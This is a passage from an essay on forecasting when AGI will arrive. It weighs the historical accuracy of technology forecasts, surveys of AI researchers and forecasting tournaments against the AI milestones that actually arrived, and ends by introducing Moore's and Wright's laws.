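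None of these versions was recorded in 1901. Wilbur's two roughly agree, since Orville was about thirty at the time, and the thousand-year version looks like an exaggeration that developed in retelling. Wilbur based his judgment on the time and money the brothers had spent and how far they still had to go. Within months they had built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements of lift, which removed much of the reason for his pessimism.

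In a talk at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, warned that hopes of getting power from changing one element into another were "the merest moonshine" (*Atomic Transmutation*, *Nature*, 1933). A fuller report in the *Times*, reproduced in the Backreaction blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), shows that he was discussing reactions set off by firing protons at atoms, and said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy that way. He was right about that method, but a biography also quotes him as doubting that people would ever control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value, which they later did.

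Rutherford may have been more optimistic about atomic energy than he said. The historian John Jenkin argues that he played it down on purpose, to postpone a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. The evidence is necessarily indirect, but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous cautious forecast did not reflect his private opinion.

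The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls realising, as he crossed a street, that an element which released two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret. Other physicists showed little interest, and one told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. His favoured element, beryllium, proved useless and had looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. His patent application also named uranium as an element whose atoms could break apart and release energy, but he never got the elements tested systematically. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the navy to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work, although chemists in Berlin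 had found that same month that neutrons split uranium.

When Szilard heard the news of uranium fission in January 1939, he wanted physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the same possibility independently, responded "Nuts!" and explained that he considered it remote, about 10%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, retells the exchange. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, records that experiments in March found about two neutrons released for each one absorbed. Fermi and Szilard then became too optimistic, concluding that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction with graphite in December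 1942.

### Why famous errors prove little

A 10% forecast can be sound even if the event happens. If physicists give ten ideas a 10% chance each and judge well, about one should work. Historians will remember that one but are unlikely to collect the other nine forecasts, which are just as relevant to whether the physicists were too cautious.

These stories are as selective as the lists of late technologies, but in the other direction. They are about technologies that arrived, such as aeroplanes and nuclear reactors, so anyone who had called them impossible or distant looks foolish. A forecaster can't learn from either kind of list how often experts are wrong.

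Outsiders occasionally do better by luck. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933 and a war with atomic bombs in 1956. Physicists announced the discovery in early 1934, and the United States dropped atomic bombs in 1945. Wells came closer than Rutherford, but his success is weak evidence that novelists can predict when AGI will arrive.

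These cases also mix three kinds of error, since an expert can be wrong about whether something will happen, when it will happen, or what it will do. Wilbur Wright was right that people would fly but wrong about the date by almost half a century. Rutherford, if the biography quotes him fairly, was wrong about whether atomic energy would ever be useful. Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible and expected it to make both bombs and industrial power, but he gave up looking for the element he needed just before other scientists found it. A forecaster who wants to correct experts' statements about AGI has to know which kind of error experts usually make.

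### Scoring *The Year 2000*

Researchers have tested technologists' foresight by scoring each entry in old lists of forecasts. The most studied list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became a leading futurist, and Anthony Wiener. It contains one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast on a scale from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, which meant at least a good prediction that had come true.

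About 45% of the forecasts passed. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. The futurist Andy Hines later assessed the list on his own and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% were close.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener must have given their hundred innovations better than an 83% chance. Their book has another list of 25 less likely innovations, which it describes as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning chances from 17% to 83%. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser uses the second list to reject the reading that they meant only that most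 of the hundred were fairly likely. If they expected more than 83 of the hundred to arrive and about 45 did, they were far too confident.

The result is weaker evidence about technologists than it appears. Kahn and Wiener were generalists writing about nearly every field. They did say a "responsible opinion" could be found for each forecast, so the list presumably reflects some specialists' hopes. Muehlhauser points out that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same hundred innovations, so there is no baseline for comparison. He also notes that the judges disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

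A list like this also captures errors in only one direction. If Kahn and Wiener expected an innovation by 2000 and it arrived in 1975, the forecast counted as correct, even if they had privately expected it in 1995. Omitting an important innovation did not lower their score. Only listed innovations that came late or never came could lower it, so the low score shows overconfidence but not that futurists expect everything too soon.

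Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, defence, aerospace and materials. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. Albright's explanation is that computing equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and forecasters could see that this would continue. This is a plausible reason to trust forecasts that rest on a sustained trend, but it gives less support to forecasts of AGI, because most of the computing forecasts that came true, such as those about business computers, extended existing uses.

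### Whether, when and what

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of past forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. But forecasts drawn from experts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

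They also found that forecasts overestimated the wait for an event as often as they underestimated it. This is the most direct evidence against adding a standard delay to experts' dates, but it leaves out censored cases, the events that have not happened. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts whose dates have passed. Thirty of the events happened sooner than forecast, 30 happened later, and 40 have not happened. The errors balance among the 60 events that happened, but 70 of the 100 forecasts were too early. An even split among realised events is therefore compatible with experts being too optimistic overall, mostly because some of the things they expect never arrive.

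Carie Mullins, who co-wrote that study, had earlier written a 2012 report for the US Defense Department on the accuracy of past technology forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins also found that method and horizon mattered more than most other attributes, and that quantitative trends gave better dates than opinion did. The report also warns against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events. Because the two studies share an author and an approach, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

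In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of around 2020. Expert assessors judged the forecasts quite accurate overall. Those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other technologies with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why.

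Other reviews show errors in both directions. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007) looks back at five decades of American forecasts. Some technologies fell short, such as the systems that were supposed to integrate whole factories in the 1980s, while others greatly exceeded expectations. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts that technology forecasts are usually far too optimistic, but notes that wireless telephony and computers sometimes surprised even their inventors and promoters.

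Those surprises mostly concerned what a technology would do once it existed. Engineers can test whether a mobile phone works, but not how many people will want to carry one. *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of lecture notes from Clemson University, also says that people need time to decide how they want to use an invention. The scored lists consist mainly of devices and capabilities, so they provide much less evidence of how well experts foresee consequences.

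### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky and the software engineer Dan Luu assessed the track records of famous futurists and reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky's essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, relies on a study he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, which scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Luu's essay, *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, mostly covers popular futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, plus a few people from the software industry. The table gives some of their results beside Albright's and Hines's.

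| Forecasts | Who marked them | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | Albright's panel | About 45% |
| The same hundred | Hines | 49%, with 25% more close |
| Clarke's predictions | Arb Research | About 47% |
| Asimov's predictions | Arb Research | About 44% |
| Heinlein's predictions | Arb Research | About 24% |
| Kurzweil's predictions | Kurzweil, as Hines reports | 78% |
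| Kurzweil's predictions | Luu | 7% |
| Steve Yegge's predictions about software | Luu | 50% |

Karnofsky was responding to the view that past futurists were so bad that nobody should try to forecast decades ahead. He thought it was enough to reject this view that writers who were often speaking casually got nearly half of their clear predictions right. Luu asked whether anyone should rely on such people, and thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's essay was too generous. Both can be right, because 45% accuracy is respectable for bold predictions but far too low for someone who sounds certain.

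How strictly forecasts are marked can affect their score more than who made them. Kurzweil's score ranges from 7% to 78%, and although the markers may not have used identical lists, a gap that large must come mostly from how they treated loose wording. "Computers will be embedded in clothing" can count as true because a few products exist, or false because hardly anyone wears them. People are also probably more generous when they mark their own forecasts. Hines gave his and his colleagues' forecasts about 67% and was surprised at how much lower Kahn and Wiener scored, but when he marked their forecasts himself, he gave them nearly the same score as Albright's panel had.

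The forecasters with better records in Luu's evaluation had detailed knowledge of a field. Yegge, for example, was a working programmer. Luu also praised how Microsoft's early leaders pictured the future of computing, although they seldom gave dates that anyone could score. The famous futurists with low scores tended to make sweeping claims about many fields. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that knowing the technology helps, much as the Tetlock study of 25-year forecasts found for nuclear proliferation.

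### Are insiders biased towards early dates?

Technologists have reasons to predict early breakthroughs in their own fields. Researchers need grants, founders need investors, and both chose their field partly because they thought it would succeed. In *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, the US National Academies warn forecasters to expect bias in data from sources with a stake in how people interpret it. They add that a forecast by one expert is particularly vulnerable to that person's bias.

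Comparing technologists' public and private predictions should help show whether early dates come from a wish to raise money or from enthusiasm. A founder who exaggerates to raise money will give a later date in private than in public, while an enthusiast will give the same early date in both. AI Impacts found later dates in surveys than in public statements, which could be a sign of public exaggeration, but people who publish predictions may simply hold bolder views.

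Armstrong's finding that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers has a similar weakness. Working on AGI may make people optimistic, or optimists may choose to work on AGI. Either way, the group's average date is likely to be too early. But if optimists choose the field, their reasons for expecting AGI soon may still be good, and forecasters should examine those reasons rather than apply a fixed correction for optimism.

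Insiders also have reasons to be too cautious. Scientists risk their reputations by predicting something that sounds like fiction. Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. A physicist who followed Fermi's rule would tend to give probabilities that were too low for anything dramatic. If Jenkin is right about Rutherford, fear of the consequences can also make public statements too cautious.

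Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred on the side of caution, as Todd's scoring found. Fye and colleagues found no general tendency towards early dates among events that had happened. The forecasts they took from government documents succeeded about as often as the rest, even though agencies often use forecasts to justify budgets. There is stronger evidence of overconfidence about whether things will happen at all. The XPT teams were therefore right to doubt experts' certainty, but they had much less evidence for assuming that every expert's date is too early.

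Vague wording and selective memory make both biases hard to measure. An enthusiast who says that AI will "transform medicine within a decade" can later cite almost any useful tool as evidence, while a sceptic can cite diseases that doctors still can't cure. Journalists repeat the statements that turned out worst, rather than those of insiders who got the timing about right or declined to give a date.

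### Correcting dates from AI researchers and company leaders

The record supports a different correction for each of the three errors. Experts deserve the most trust when they say that something can be done, because their predictions come true more often than those made by other methods. Their dates need a wider range, and their stated confidence should be lowered, especially for technology that has no working version yet.

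Suppose a company leader says at the end of 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2029, about three years away. A forecaster who follows Fye and colleagues might treat the actual wait as equally likely to be shorter or longer than three years. If half of all such waits also fall between half and twice the predicted length, and AGI arrives along the lines the leader expects, it has a 25% chance of arriving by the middle of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029 and 75% by the end of 2032.

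The forecaster then has to allow for the leader being wrong about whether current methods will get there. Albright's results suggest a rough discount, since 45% of all the "very likely" innovations arrived and 80% of those in computers and communication did. Multiplying the chances by 60%, about midway between those rates, lowers them to 15%, 30% and 45%. If errors in the predicted wait follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster reaches even odds around 2035. That is six years after the leader's date and over a decade before LEAP's superforecasters reach even odds.

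Every input here is open to challenge. The 80% comes mostly from forecasts that extended existing products, which AGI does not, so a sceptic could reasonably use a lower discount than 60%. The hundred forecasts were also made 33 years ahead, and short-range forecasts usually do better. The calculation also assumes that the leader's date is informative, which a forecaster can check by seeing whether the leader's dates have moved when AI progress was faster or slower than expected.

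Surveying many researchers avoids some of the problems of relying on a single leader's forecast. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the late 1940s, asks experts for forecasts and reasons, shows them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and lets them revise over several rounds. This prevents a forceful or senior person from dominating the group. It can't remove a bias the whole group shares, and the pressure towards consensus may hide the views of a well-informed minority. In the winter of 1938–39, a panel of physicists would probably have given a chain reaction a low probability, and the median forecast would have hidden Szilard's reasons for taking it seriously.

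Claims about what AGI will do need the most caution. A company leader who predicts that AI will cure most diseases or replace half of office workers within a few years is forecasting how hospitals, employers and regulators will behave, as well as how the technology will develop. Knowing how to train a model helps only with forecasting the technology.

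## AI milestones reached earlier than forecast

Besides technologists' general accuracy, forecasters can check past predictions about AI specifically. Researchers, superforecasters and others have put dates or probabilities on particular achievements, such as beating a Go champion or winning a mathematics medal, and many of these came sooner than most of these people expected. People who expect AGI early often cite these cases, but the cases form a reference class only if somebody wrote the forecasts down beforehand and scored them afterwards.

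The best-known case is Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in an interview with *Wired* that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Coulom's date was about eight years too late, and Simon's date for chess was thirty years too early. People remember both guesses because they were wrong, so they are weak evidence about forecasts in general. A survey is better evidence because the organisers fix the list of achievements before anyone knows which ones will come early.

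### The researcher surveys

The 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers asked about 32 milestones as well as human-level AI, and the same team repeated the questions with the same wording in 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared both sets of answers with what had happened by then. The table gives some of the median dates. The theorem outcome came after Alexander's essay.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
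| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer well where no answer is clearly correct | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

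The 2016 answers looked very good. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast date and six came later. Only the milestone for the video game *Angry Birds* fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

Nine of the milestones in the 2022 survey had happened by 2023, all before the researchers' median dates and eight before their 90% ranges began. Three had happened before the survey went out, including the poker milestone, which researchers still placed five years in the future. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, and researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. Researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

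As of 2023, nine of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey had come earlier than their median forecast dates and none had come late. None could have come late yet, because every median date was 2024 or later, so this count makes the survey look more one-sided than it was. But eight milestones came before the researchers' forecast ranges, and at most about three should have if those ranges had been sound.

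Few people answered both surveys, but Alexander doubts that the field became worse at forecasting in six years. He suggests that many respondents named a wait that sounded reasonable, roughly three years for easy things, five to ten for harder ones and fifty for the hardest. The forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later between the surveys, half of the time that had passed. Forecasts made this way are accurate when progress happens to match them, as it did after 2016, and too late when progress speeds up.

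The researchers' good score for 2016 also depended on which question wording Alexander graded. Researchers asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes said about 2020, and AI did it in 2021. Others, asked for the probability that it would happen by 2026, said 50%. The first answer was off by about a year and the second by about five. For human-level AI, the two wordings produced forecasts of 2061 and 2138. The researchers' apparent accuracy in 2016 and inaccuracy in 2022 therefore partly reflect how the questions were worded.

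### The XPT's first results

The XPT avoids some of these problems, because most of its short-run questions had a closing date and the organisers rewarded accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers the organisers knew by mid-2025. Four concerned AI ability. Three of these asked for the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

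| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further out on every question. The olympiad result exaggerates their underestimate a little, because the question asked what year AI would win gold and could be scored by now only if AI won early. Without it, the averages rise to 12% and 30%, which are still low.

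The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The forecasters therefore weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Some of their advantage on AI may come from expecting progress in general rather than from knowing the field.

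Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to look slightly better than the no-change rule but not better than the trend rule.

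The questions were easy for the simple rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, superforecasters usually gain their advantage by adjusting a base rate with judgment, and here the adjustments did not help.

### LEAP's forecasts and the mathematics of 2026

LEAP's panel began forecasting in mid-2025, when ChatGPT was more than two years old and earlier forecasts were widely known to have been too low, but its forecasts were also too low.

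| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
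| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts, 60% chance | September 2026 |

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. When LEAP asked its panel about it in April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel had expected that much progress to take about eight months. The panel's programming forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledged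 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached this figure soon after the survey that produced the forecast. On FrontierMath, 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. This minority was about right on the score, but AI reached it before 2030.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering a million dollars for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public about AI's chances on these problems between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

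An AI system has solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, found the proof within 88 hours of starting. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still directed the work by giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moving more agents onto Navier–Stokes after an early success with a related problem, and passing useful ideas between groups.

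A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it working with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof are both correct, after several independently written programs had checked the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge's work took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

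The median LEAP expert's 60% chance over about fifteen years works out to about 6% a year if the yearly chance stays constant, and less in the first year if the experts expected AI to keep improving. That forecast therefore implied a chance of at most about 1 in 17 for the Navier–Stokes result. One such surprise could be luck, but a second proof ten weeks later makes that explanation much harder to accept, although both proofs came from the same burst of progress. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had done worse, since their median date of about 2054 was 28 years too late.

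### Who came closest

In Todd's ranking, AI experts forecast progress better than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated its speed, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months usually arrived in six to eighteen months.

*AI 2027* was also too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario put a year away took sixteen months. This is an unusually small error for a scenario that many people considered outlandish. The scenario also described what its forecasters thought was the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median dates.

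Todd's ranking needs some caution because he is grading his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He openly reports his misses. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was above most of the panel but far below the result, and he gave a Millennium-type proof a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's explanation of the misses matters more for the reference class than the ranking does. Progress had sped up during 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Many, including Todd, assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. The faster pace continued, so nearly every forecast from that period was too low. Todd had also misread how test scores rise. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain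 can signal a large later one.

The list of early milestones contains far fewer independent cases than entries. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and the olympiad medal all came early for largely the same reason. A forecaster who treats twenty early milestones as twenty independent cases will be much too confident that the next one will also come early.

### Forecasts that were close and milestones that came late

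Some forecasters did well. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
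| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The large errors were on money, which the forecasters underestimated by half, and public worry, which they overestimated threefold.

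Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Of these respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The superforecasters in the XPT were more accomplished and mostly less interested in AI. The difference in results suggests that following the field closely prevents much of the underestimation. The survey's timing may also explain part of the difference, because the newest models had just scored much higher on several of these tests, and the organisers updated the survey's reference scores to include them.

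In this group of people who follow AI, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores for the following year than the others did, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference was too small to mean anything.

Other milestones came late. In 2023, Alexander's list of unmet milestones included folding laundry as well as the best humans, which the 2016 researchers had expected by about 2021. By September 2026, the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent public forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and marked four as misses. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's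 that agents would join the workforce that year. The hit was the olympiad medal. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold, so its 20% success rate is no better as a base rate than a list of famous surprises.

The milestones reached earlier than forecast were mostly exams, contests and proofs, where a computer or a jury can mark the answer. The late ones were mostly jobs or tasks with physical objects. Most definitions of AGI are closer to the late group, since they cover a long list of jobs.

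### Benchmarks and real work

The main question is therefore how well benchmark scores reflect performance on real work. Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench's problems are tidy, with quick feedback and little parallel work, while actual AI research involves millions of lines of code. A system can match human experts on the benchmark and still be unable to replace them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference between AI models' performance on benchmarks and on real research tasks. OpenAI and Google had published data on how their own staff use AI, including the length of real research task that the models complete with 80% success. Naam compared these lengths with the METR time horizons expected from the same models' general benchmark scores. The expected horizon was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. OpenAI's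 internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

Forecasts that rely on benchmarks may still be useful despite a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work, because the gap may only mean a delay. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, and 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmarks by a bit more than two and a half years if both grew at that rate. Naam finds that the gap is widening, and the delay would be longer if that continues. If real work always improved more slowly than the benchmarks, there would be no fixed delay. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell which of these is true, and the benchmark figures in Naam's comparison were converted from other scores, not measured directly.

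In mathematics, test scores did predict progress on new discoveries. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and making new discoveries, but AI went from scoring 40% on FrontierMath to solving hundreds of important open problems in under a year. Other fields may not follow as quickly, because a proof is far easier to check than most professional work.

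People who agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much later dates, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a worse guide to general ability, not because he expects scores to rise slowly.

### How far early milestones should move an AGI date

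In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance, and AI experts a 46% chance, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. A forecaster who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have said about 33%.

The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If all four outcomes reflect the single fact that AI systems improved faster than expected, they should count as about one observation. The forecaster's trust in the experts then rises from 50% to between 68% and 79%, and the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2050 rises from 33% to between 38% and 41%. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and the probability of AGI by 2050 would reach nearly 46%.

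The benchmark surprises therefore justify a move of 5 to 13 percentage points, if each group based its AGI date and its benchmark forecasts on the same view of AI. That assumption is doubtful, because the organisers found that short-run accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to participants' beliefs about long-term risks. The calculation also considers only the two groups' views. Both groups gave the outcomes low probabilities, so progress may be faster than even the experts expected, which would justify a larger move.

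Forecasters should also correct for early milestones only once. The XPT's answers date from 2022, and AGI forecasts have moved much earlier since. In 2026, LEAP's median dates for AGI were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Moving either date earlier because AI won an olympiad medal in 2025 would count the medal twice, since both groups already knew about it.

Early milestones should change today's forecast dates only if the panel had not already seen them, as with the two proofs of autumn 2026, or if they show that forecasters habitually correct too little. In principle, the direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable. If past revisions show that the next one will probably be towards an earlier date, the forecaster should make that change now. A run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that forecasters are correcting too little, although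 the evidence is weak when a single burst of progress caused them all.

There is fairly good evidence that forecasters correct too little in the short run. In a contest on benchmark scores described by Sarma and colleagues, machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept guessing too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is a more striking example, because Cotra placed third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the time horizon at 50% success would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, a figure already raised to allow for faster progress. Within two months, METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was rough, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks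 hard enough to separate the best models.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. On one Metaculus question about general AI, the community's forecast fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, rose by about fifteen years for no obvious reason, and fell again in April 2022. Alexander notes that the Google paper that apparently caused the second drop mostly confirmed what forecasters already suspected.

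Superforecasters on LEAP seem to have learned more than the experts from milestones arriving earlier than forecast. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. If the length of tasks AI can complete at that success rate kept doubling at its 2019–2025 pace, it would go from 1.5 hours to eight, about 2.4 doublings, in the second half of 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

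## Technologies that improve along a measured curve

A forecaster who extends METR's time horizon at its past rate treats AI like computer chips, solar panels and gene sequencing, whose cost or performance changed by a fairly steady percentage each year. A big advantage of this class over the others is that researchers have tested its forecasts against outcomes thousands of times. The XPT's participants failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend, and might have done better by relying on this class more. But a curve gives only a rate of progress, so to get a date for AGI, a forecaster also has to say how far along the curve AGI lies.

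### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage a year:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(μt)

If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves every seven years.

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of aeroplanes depended on how many people had already built:

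cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

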